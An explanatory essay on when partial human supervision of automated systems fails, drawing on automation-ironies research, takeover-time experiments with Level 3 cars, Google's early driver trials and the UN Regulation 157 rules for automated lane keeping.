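# When Partial Human Oversight of Autonomous Systems Stops Being Possible

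## What a human supervisor needs, and how supervision fails

Under partial oversight, a person supervises a machine that does most of the work by itself, and steps in when something goes wrong. Drivers do this in cars that steer and brake on their own, soldiers at the consoles of air-defence weapons, and programmers with AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out a task over many steps.

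Partial oversight covers the arrangements between a person performing, approving or closely checking every action and nobody watching at all. In some deployments, every level of partial oversight may be either unworkable or more dangerous than both close supervision and none. An operator who wants to automate further would then have to move directly from close supervision to none, without the gradual reduction that developers often assume is possible as the machine improves. Whether such deployments exist depends mostly on what a supervisor can do in practice.

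### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human supervision come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input. The US Department of Defense draws nearly the same lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but its definition of "in the loop" is broader and includes some guided missiles that find their own way to a target a person chose. Outside weapons, the terms are used more loosely. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) defines "in the loop" as direct human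 involvement, "on the loop" as human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and "out of the loop" as no human at all.

Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. For example, a person with a screen and an override button is out of the loop if no one in that position could intervene in time.

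For cars, the standard scale has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warnings or momentary emergency help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and watch the road |
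| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the system |
| 3 | Conditional | All the driving, within set operating limits | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High | All the driving within set limits, and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nothing |
| 5 | Full | All the driving, wherever a typical driver could manage | Nothing |

At Level 2, the person is still officially the driver. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in what happens when the system fails or nears its limits. At Level 3 a person has to take over, while a Level 4 car brings itself to a fallback state, such as a stop out of traffic. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the person's role at Level 3 as "you must be available to take over upon request".

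SAE International defines its levels of driving automation by the role the design assigns to the person, regardless of what the person does. A driver who neglects the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. So a car can be classified as Level 2 while nobody is watching the road, and the scale has no separate level for this case.

### Watching and being able to act

Laws and standards often require "human oversight" without stating what the human should be able to do. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to fix this by distinguishing oversight from control. Control covers operational measures taken before or during use to prevent a failure, such as a programmed speed limit, a shutdown procedure or required human approval. Oversight covers policy and review, including audits, incident reports and the correction of past decisions. It detects failures, repairs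 them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only if the overseer has a control to use, such as a working brake.

In these terms, partial oversight is active oversight, meaning real-time watching, combined with a control. Many systems work well without that combination. Banks catch some fraud only after the payment and then reverse it, so reviewing afterwards is enough. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to watch, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood give a harder example, a language model that changes code in a complex piece of software. A person can read each change as it arrives, but even the software's own developers often do not understand what a change will affect, so reading the changes is not a real check. Manheim and Homewood conclude that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that whoever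 deploys a system must argue that the supervision is sufficient for the particular risk, not just point to a human in the loop.

### Five conditions

A supervisor who is supposed to prevent harm needs five things.

- A working link. The machine's situation has to reach the supervisor and the supervisor's command has to reach the machine. In a driver's seat this is seldom a problem. For a remote weapon it can be the whole problem: the Congressional Research Service gives operation where communications are degraded or denied as the expected use of autonomous weapons.
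- Enough time to act before the harm is done.
- Attention, at the moment when the error happens.
- Understanding of what the machine is doing and of what correct behaviour would look like.
- Capacity, meaning few enough machines or decisions for one person to handle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe agents that produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

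The time condition can take the form of an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time until the harm is irreversible

Both sides start from the moment the error begins, which may be well before any alarm sounds. The other four conditions feed into the left-hand side. A wandering mind lengthens the noticing, an opaque machine lengthens the understanding, a queue of other alerts delays everything, and a dead link makes the last term infinite. Slides that NASA hosts on automation failures keep noticing that something is wrong apart from understanding what is wrong, and a person can manage the former and still run out of time on the latter. (How long drivers need to take back a car is something experimenters have measured in detail.)

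Designers can also increase the right-hand side of the inequality, the time available to the person, by slowing the machine, adding a delay before any irreversible step, or providing a fallback state that the machine can reach unaided. Whether the inequality holds therefore depends on the speeds and stakes of the deployment, and the same machine may satisfy it in one setting but not in another.

### Bainbridge's ironies

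*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why human monitoring fails. It covers chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also check that the automatic systems work. Bainbridge argued that this remaining work is close to impossible, for reasons that compound one another.

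Manual control skills decay without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time has become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people easily retrieve only what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. A supervisor also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for it. Someone called in by an alarm starts without that knowledge, usually when the plant is behaving oddly and takes more skill than usual to control.

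Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens on the source they are watching. Alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. If a computer is used because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

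Her last irony concerns money. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the largest investment in training the human.

Later researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley describes the conundrum that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. According to slides on the National Academies site, a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2013) similarly found that people look less at the underlying process at higher degrees of automation, and so miss failures.

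Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, claiming that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence consists of developers' own reports of boredom and approval fatigue. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan of many steps is already running. This is a fair distinction, but it shows only that the task is harder, and how far practice might help remains an open question.

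### What happens when errors become rare

The best numbers come from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite similar rises across many tasks, from about 10% to 30–40%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and lists trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards among those affected.

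Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues favour the explanation that people can still tell a target from a non-target about as well as before, but demand more evidence before they report one. Telling people after each trial whether they were right seems to matter a great deal. In one road-hazard experiment that they review, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The cause matters in practice because breaks and shorter shifts might prevent mind wandering, but would do less for someone who has learned that the answer is nearly always "nothing there", as a driver arguably has after months without problems from the car.

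### A small model of the forced jump

The catch rate is the share of a machine's dangerous errors that the supervisor stops before they do harm. If every uncaught error causes one harm, then

harm = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Three invented machines, each running for 1,000 hours, show how the middle can be the worst place to be.

| Arrangement | Dangerous errors | Catch rate | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
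| Poor machine, alert supervisor | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Better machine, bored supervisor | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Very good machine, nobody watching | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 |

Between the top row and the middle row, the machine's error rate falls tenfold, but harm rises because the share of errors that the supervisor misses grows fourteenfold, from 5% to 70%. The middle row is the worst only if the share of missed errors grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The out-of-the-loop problem does not settle whether this happens, which is an empirical question. Bainbridge and Endsley give good reasons to expect supervisors to catch a smaller share of errors, but they do not show that the drop is large enough to increase harm.

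The visual-search figures, however, suggest that total harm falls as failures become rarer, even though people miss a larger share of them. If half of 1,000 trials contain targets and people miss 7% of them, 35 targets get through. If only 1% of the trials contain targets and people miss 30% of them, three get through. Missed targets fall by more than 90% because targets are fifty times rarer but only about four times as likely to be missed. A laboratory search is an imperfect stand-in for supervision, because participants know that searching is their job and are looking at the screen, while a supervisor may be looking at a phone. Still, anyone who claims that a deployment has no safe middle needs catch rates from that deployment, not just general claims about human inattention.

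The arithmetic limits the claim in another way. Removing the supervisor from the middle row raises harm from 0.7 to 1.0, since even a bored supervisor catches some errors. The 0.1 in the bottom row comes entirely from the better machine. Removing the human is safe only once the machine has that error rate, which is hard to establish without a supervisor to record the errors. The period of greater harm also ends once the machine makes fewer than 0.5 dangerous errors per 1,000 hours, because it then causes less harm than the top row even if its supervisor is asleep.

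The formula leaves out harm that supervisors cause, as when Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator takes over and makes the plant oscillate, or a driver grabs the wheel for no reason. In the middle row, the supervisor prevents 0.3 harms per 1,000 hours. If mistaken interventions cause more than that, the same machine is safer alone, and the case for removing the person doesn't depend on having a better machine.

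### Physics, human limits and cost

Operators who say they had no choice but to remove the human may mean different things. Sometimes supervision is physically impossible because the harm arrives before any person could respond, or because no signal can get through. Training cannot change that, but a slower machine or a narrower task might. Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. People who say they were forced into full autonomy tend to leave out that option.

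Human limits are less absolute. A person could respond in time but usually will not, because of boredom, lost skill or overload. There are remedies for these problems, though the evidence for them is uneven. Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating supervisors between tasks, enforced breaks, regular work without the AI, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Her objection may not apply if supervisors know that some errors are planted as tests, but checking for those errors still uses some of their limited attention.

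Expense and delay are the weakest reasons for going without an alert supervisor, and probably the most common. The operator could provide one, perhaps by having two people work short shifts, but does not want to pay them or wait for their decisions. That may be sensible where the stakes are low, but it is still a choice, and an operator who calls it a necessity should have to show how much money and time supervision would have taken.

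### Is there only one scale?

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating human control and automation as two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. The argument so far has placed them at opposite ends of a single line, which he thinks is a mistake. He traces that view to a ten-step list that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, running from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human, and he faults the SAE levels for also assuming that more automation must mean less control. A modern camera automates much of the work, but its user still decides what the picture will be. Surgical robots let surgeons make finer cuts than their hands could make alone. Shneiderman argues that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control in complex and poorly understood tasks.

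He concedes an exception for airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons, which have to act too fast for a human to intervene. He classes these as high automation and low control, provided they are designed very carefully, tested extensively and monitored continually in use. So he hardly differs from the believers in a forced jump about deployments where human oversight fails only for lack of time.

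They differ over the rest, where Shneiderman's best examples avoid the difficulty more than they solve it. The photographer and the surgeon are busy directing the machine, so neither has to sit idle for weeks and then catch a dangerous error within seconds. Shneiderman shows that a designer can often replace the job of watching the machine with a better one, which is an alternative to the jump wherever the task allows it.

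SAE International notes that its levels of automation combine the division of roles between person and system with the conditions in which the system drives, for simplicity, although the two are independent. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed, enclosed courses where hardly anything unexpected can happen. An operator who finds no workable form of partial oversight on open roads can therefore keep the machine fully autonomous and limit where it drives.

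## Drivers asked to take back the wheel: Google's tests and the takeover experiments

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, planned to sell a car that would drive itself on highways and hand control back to the driver in difficult situations. After testing the idea with its own employees, it dropped the plan and worked only on cars that need no driver. Its reasons are still an argument against Level 3 cars.

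### The employees on the freeway

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial that began in autumn 2012, when the project lent Lexus cars to volunteers from among Google employees outside the team for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention 100% of the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

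The drivers liked the car. One woman said she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But over the following weeks, people stopped paying enough attention, and one man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone.

The public first saw Google's test films in October 2017. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reported for Reuters that they dated from 2013 and showed employees napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, called the findings "pretty scary" and said that drivers found it hard to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness". According to Krafcik, who joined only in 2015, the company gave up on handovers a couple of days after the napping incident. Waymo's own account from 2015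 describes a less abrupt decision, in which the team spent some time thinking about ways to keep drivers engaged and also wanted to build something for people who cannot drive.

Waymo's safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), calls the system Level 3 and says the driver had to take over "at a moment's notice". But the volunteers had promised to watch the road throughout, which is the driver's role at Level 2. So the trial showed that people who promise to supervise a car soon stop doing it, even when they are being filmed. It was a weaker test of the product Google was giving up, a car that lets the driver look away and sounds an alert when the driver must take over. Google's published accounts also leave out how many people took part, how often they lapsed and how long they needed to take over.

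The films are good evidence that attention failed. Krafcik's remark about contextual awareness is about understanding, which is a different condition, and a film of someone napping can't show how well that person would drive after an alert. To measure that, experimenters have now handed control back to drivers many times, mostly in simulators.

### How long a takeover takes

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Some end the interval earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Liang and colleagues prefer the later moment because reaching for the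 wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in every situation.

The main figures on takeover time come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The highest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, of which they used about a third. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seats first, so takeover time partly reflects what they choose to do.

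Some of the experiments varied one thing at a time, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate its effect.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
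| Audible request, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests rest on five or fewer studies each. Practice may skew the rest of the data, because most of these experiments put each participant through several takeovers in one session. An owner whose car has not requested a takeover in months is more like a first-time participant, and probably expects a request even less.

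Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. A car that allows only for the average takeover time will give these slower drivers too little time, and they are also the ones experiments measure least accurately. Researchers left participants who did not react before the simulated collision out of the average, which makes the averages too low. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their results cannot establish what warning time is safe. A typical experiment with about 20 participants has little chance of catching a failure that happens once in a thousand requests.

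On real roads, drivers seem to respond faster. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed field tests of autonomous cars in California from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues report that this dataset covers 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, and they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains that the times come from reports California required from companies testing autonomous cars. The people at the wheel were supervising a test vehicle and were supposed to be watching the road already, whereas many of the simulator participants were reading, watching videos or talking on the phone. The gap could come from the simulator or from the difference in attention, and these data cannot separate the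 two. Since only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, there is little evidence on how fast an ordinary owner watching a film would take over on a real motorway.

### Too little warning and too much

The time budget is how long the driver has to take over before the car reaches a situation it cannot handle. Experiments often use 7 seconds, and researchers have recommended anything from 5 to 15. With a short budget, drivers respond quickly but often badly, braking or steering harshly before they have taken in what is around them. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution against treating a short takeover time as a sign of safety.

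Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested the seven-second budget on 57 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position. Then the car beeped three times and showed a message asking the driver to take over, with a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. The driver had to pull out, pass the crash and return to the lane. Each person did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and harder or easier versions of the memory task.

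In heavier traffic, drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision, and felt less safe and more rushed. The memory task also reduced their safety margin, though it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Drivers did best when they had about five or six seconds left after their first conscious input. A time budget of seven seconds is too short by that standard, since it leaves only one or two seconds to make that first input. A driver who responds in 2.7 seconds would need roughly eight or nine. Even that may be too little, because the request always came within a minute of the car taking over, before drivers had time to get bored.

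A warning can also come too early. A driver who hears an alarm and sees nothing wrong may think it is false. In an earlier experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers with a nine-second interval paid more attention to their other task than drivers with a seven-second interval. Their review combines the two effects into an inverted U, in which outcomes improve up to a point as the time budget grows and then decline.

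Many experiments show that short budgets are harmful, but the decline after the curve's peak is a hypothesis that Liang and colleagues want others to test. Their measure of outcome includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety to remain high with long budgets. In one study they review, older drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. If long warnings were dangerous, Level 3 would have to work within a narrow range of budgets, but so far they seem to be mostly an inconvenience. The harder problem is that a car can give a long warning only when it can predict the need for one. It can predict the end of its approved stretch of motorway minutes ahead, but it may have only two seconds' notice of debris behind a lorry.

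### Touching the wheel and regaining the picture

A driver can technically take over from an automated car and still have little idea what it is doing. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) put 40 people in a simulator that drove itself around a highway circuit at 55 or 65 mph until the automation switched off near an S-shaped curve. The drivers had to take over and stay in their lane. They unintentionally left it in 69% of cases, yet all but one described their takeover as successful. Half did not notice the warning icon on the central console, although a sound accompanied it. Most responded first by steering and accelerating, and about a third of those later remembered braking.

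The sample was small, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Still, these drivers' errors are closer to what Krafcik meant by lost contextual awareness than anything in the films. The drivers had control of the car but were wrong about where it was going. A catch rate based on logs of only the first input would be too high, because it would include these drivers as successful takeovers. The average maximum drift also rose with speed, from 3 feet at 55 mph to 6.5 feet at 65 mph.

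### Drivers who fall asleep

Other drivers have nodded off as Google's volunteers did. Wörle and Metz (2023), in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, had 30 people use a simulated Level 3 car on six drives of 30 to 90 minutes, with 15 seconds to respond to each request to take over. The participants could do other things but had to stay alert enough to take over, and the researchers read them the German law that requires this. Two of the drives were deliberately dull, with fog and little traffic. Participants began one of those two at six in the morning, after sleeping no more than four hours.

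Recordings of brain activity confirmed that 14 of the 30 participants fell asleep at least once. The researchers had not expected this from people using a Level 3 car. After the first drive, 17 participants said they would sleep in such a car in real life, even if only very rarely. Eleven of those 17 knew that the rules did not allow it, so clearer instructions would have changed little.

On the drive after the short night, the driver was asleep for 25 of the 86 takeover requests. The sleepers did not always do worse. When heavy rain forced a takeover, observers recorded errors by 5 of the 13 drivers who had been asleep and 11 of the 15 who had been awake. Wörle and Metz suggest that the people who let themselves sleep may be those who wake up well, and they note that none of the situations was critical. Because the sleepers selected themselves, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect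 of sleep.

*Sleep inertia in automated driving* (Wörle, Metz and Baumann, 2021) had avoided that problem by testing the same 31 drivers both alert and just after waking. Fifteen seconds after waking, they made more errors than when alert. Their lane keeping was much worse for three minutes, and they held their speed less steadily for at least ten. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), 24 drivers short of sleep napped for up to an hour and then had 30 seconds to take over. They made more errors after deeper sleep, but the length of the nap hardly mattered.

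How much time would be enough is less clear. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025), nine people took over after a nap without any time pressure. They took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 at most, though people in no hurry may take longer than they need. *Resync* (2021) cites earlier work by Wörle and colleagues in which 60 seconds appeared sufficient. By either figure, someone who has been asleep needs far more than the ten seconds usual at Level 3.

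These experimenters mostly wanted tired participants, so their results do not show how often a rested owner would fall asleep. But in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021), even people who had kept to their normal sleep schedules felt sleepier, fell asleep involuntarily more often and reacted more slowly when supervising a self-driving car than when they drove themselves.

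Level 3 may counter drowsiness better than Level 2 because it lets drivers do other things. Wörle and Metz cite studies in which other activities counteracted drowsiness. Holding a phone slows the takeover by more than a second, but Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that a hands-free screen adds much less delay. UDV, the German insurers' accident research group, advises in *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* that a Level 3 drive with nothing else to do should last no more than 15 minutes. It also found that tired drivers who got enough warning, which it puts at 12 to 15 seconds, handled the situation about as well as people who had been driving manually. The car therefore has to detect whether a driver is tired or asleep, because the two call for different warnings.

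### Whether Google had to skip Level 3

Defenders of Level 3 can fairly reply that most awake drivers respond in well under ten seconds. The slowest group among the examples in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who were reading when the request came, took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Ten seconds is about three standard deviations above that average, so nearly all of them would have touched the controls in time. Many would not have had the further five or six seconds in which drivers did best, but drivers can usually still take over with less time, if less comfortably.

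For the slow minority, Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would estimate how long the driver will need to take over in the current traffic, using sensors in the wheel and pedals, a camera on the driver's eyes and its own view of the road. It would then add time for the manoeuvre. A driver using a phone in dense traffic would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road. The idea is sensible, but it has had little testing outside simulators, and it cannot give the driver more time when the car detects a hazard late. Zhang and colleagues would rather improve the car's sensors so that it detects hazards sooner.

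Driver monitoring could deal with sleep more directly, by waking drivers as soon as their eyes close instead of waiting for an emergency. This doesn't require predicting how long a takeover will take. But cameras work less well in poor light or when their view is blocked, and UDV doubts that technical systems can assess a driver's condition with certainty.

Google's 2015 account mentions none of this, except that the company spent some time thinking about the problem. People had stopped paying attention in its cars because of human limits, but slower speeds, longer warnings or a camera that reacted to closed eyes were all physically possible. Google had a choice, and made it partly because it preferred a car that non-drivers could use. The experiments support its refusal to sell the system it had tried, which might have needed an alert driver at any moment at 65 mph. They do not show that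 every Level 3 car is more dangerous than both a closely supervised car and a driverless one. Showing that would require crash rates for all three on comparable roads, which takeover experiments do not measure.

The risk also depends heavily on what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. In the experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, the simulated car came to a standstill if the driver had not taken over after 30 seconds. If a car can reliably stop like this, a sleeping driver may block a lane instead of crashing at high speed, although a stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard. A car that can also always get itself out of traffic is at Level 4.

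## The rules for Level 3 cars and the Mercedes Drive Pilot

UN Regulation 157, the main international rule for Level 3 cars, requires a car to stop by itself if the driver does not take over. It came into force in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to it. It applies on motorways and similar roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. At first the rule allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The revised text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h it allows only cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a stopping place.

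While the system is on, it has to manage every situation, including its own failures. Where national law allows, the driver can watch a film on the car's screen.

### From the first warning to the stop

The car must first check that a driver is present and available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a request to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The car must also have detected at least two signs of an available driver within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movement, or use of a control that only the driver operates. Otherwise, it warns the driver at once and must issue a transition demand if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds.

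The car must also demand that the driver take over when it approaches a limit it knows about, such as its motorway exit. It must do so early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather, a load falling from a lorry or a system fault, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

A transition demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the film on the car's screen stops. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or jolt. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it is not allowed to stop unless something like an obstacle forces it to. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system switches off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors. That check would catch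 someone who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but not people like those in the simulator study who took control, believed all was well and drifted out of their lane.

After the handover, the car must not switch to a driver-assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. The only exceptions are a steering aid that fades out and emergency functions such as automatic braking. The driver therefore goes from doing none of the driving to doing nearly all of it. In December 2025, Germany and the UK proposed letting cars fall back to assisted driving under a newer set of rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

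If the driver does not respond to a takeover demand, the car waits at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach, which is its own lane if it cannot change lanes. The system then turns itself off, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

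In an emergency, the car acts without waiting for the driver. When only hard braking, at 5 m/s² or more, could prevent a collision, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve. The regulation is quite exact about another vehicle that pulls in ahead at a lower speed. The car has to avoid hitting it if, when the other vehicle enters the lane,

time to collision > speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

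provided that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h (10 m/s) more slowly, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average just to make a first input. So the car has to deal with the sudden hazards that no warning could announce in time, and the driver's job is to take over in situations that develop more slowly.

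Recent amendments have not changed this sequence. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records an amendment on lane changes and the state of the system after a restart, adopted by 37 votes to none. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists proposals on safety management and cars that cross borders, for a vote in March 2027.

### Nineteen seconds without a driver

The distance that a car covers without any human help, from the transition demand to the stop, follows from its speed v in metres per second:

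distance = 10v + v² ÷ (2 × 4)

time = 10 + v ÷ 4

| Speed | Driving on for 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum range of forward sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m in 4 s | 201 m in 14 s | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m in 7 s | 351 m in 17 s | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m in 9 s | 524 m in 19 s | 150 m |

These totals assume that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes. It needs less road if it slows down during those ten seconds, and more if it waits longer to brake.

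The last column matters because the car may have to drive well beyond the range its sensors covered when it issued the demand. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres before it starts to brake, but its sensors need to reach only 150 metres. In the remaining 200 metres or so, it may meet a queue or a vehicle changing lanes, and it has to respond before the driver is ready to take over.

If the driver falls asleep, the car could be without an available driver for even longer. If the last sign of availability came just before the driver nodded off, the car may take 30 seconds to determine that the driver is unavailable. It may then spend 15 seconds on the first warning and at least ten on the transition demand. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres before it began to brake. A carmaker can shorten this by making the car react as soon as the driver's eyes close, but the regulation does not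 require it. A driver who wakes at the transition demand has about ten seconds before the car begins to brake, but experiments have found more driving errors even 15 seconds after waking.

### How much of Level 4 is already there

A lawful Level 3 car must therefore drive competently for 14 to 19 seconds without usable help from a human. Those seconds could come at any time, so the car must be capable of this whenever the system is on. It must also detect when the driver needs to take over. If it misreads the road and doesn't detect the error, it issues no demand, and a driver who is watching a film will not correct it. In the earlier model of harm, the catch rate for such errors is close to zero, as it is in a driverless car, so the error rate has to be about as low as a driverless car would need on the same road.

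Under Regulation 157, a system poses an "unreasonable risk" if it raises the overall level of risk above that of a competently and carefully driven manual car. The manufacturer has to show that the system does not increase risk, either overall or in any type of situation relevant to safety. The approval authority checks parts of this argument and runs tests. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in the UK should meet the legal threshold for self-driving, which is that no individual needs to control or monitor the vehicle.

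So Level 3 already requires carmakers to provide much of the assurance needed for Level 4, but for several reasons it does not require all of it.

Stopping in a lane is easier than finishing the trip or even getting out of traffic. Regulation 157 allows a car to stop in its own lane where nothing better is possible, and a car approved only up to 60 km/h may never be able to do better. Such stops are also rarer with a driver on board. Suppose a fleet issues 1,000 transition demands and drivers respond to 990 of them, so ten cars stop on the motorway. Without drivers, a car would stop whenever it could not solve the problem itself, which could happen up to 1,000 times. If each stop in a live lane carries the same risk of a rear-end crash, the driverless fleet could have up to 100 times as many of those crashes.

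Severe failures are another exception. If the brakes or power supply fail, or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the car may begin its manoeuvre without waiting the ten seconds. According to the United Nations text, the system may no longer meet the regulation's requirements after a severe failure, and should then aim to return control to the driver safely. The human is still the last resort in these cases, and may have very little time. Severe failures are by definition very unlikely, so they don't invalidate the general argument, but a car with nobody in it would need another way to handle them.

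AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, describes a framework that UN member countries adopted in June 2026. The framework separates features that need a person to fall back on from features that don't, but it requires both to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A related proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157. Manufacturers might then be able to replace the fixed ten seconds with any interval they can justify.

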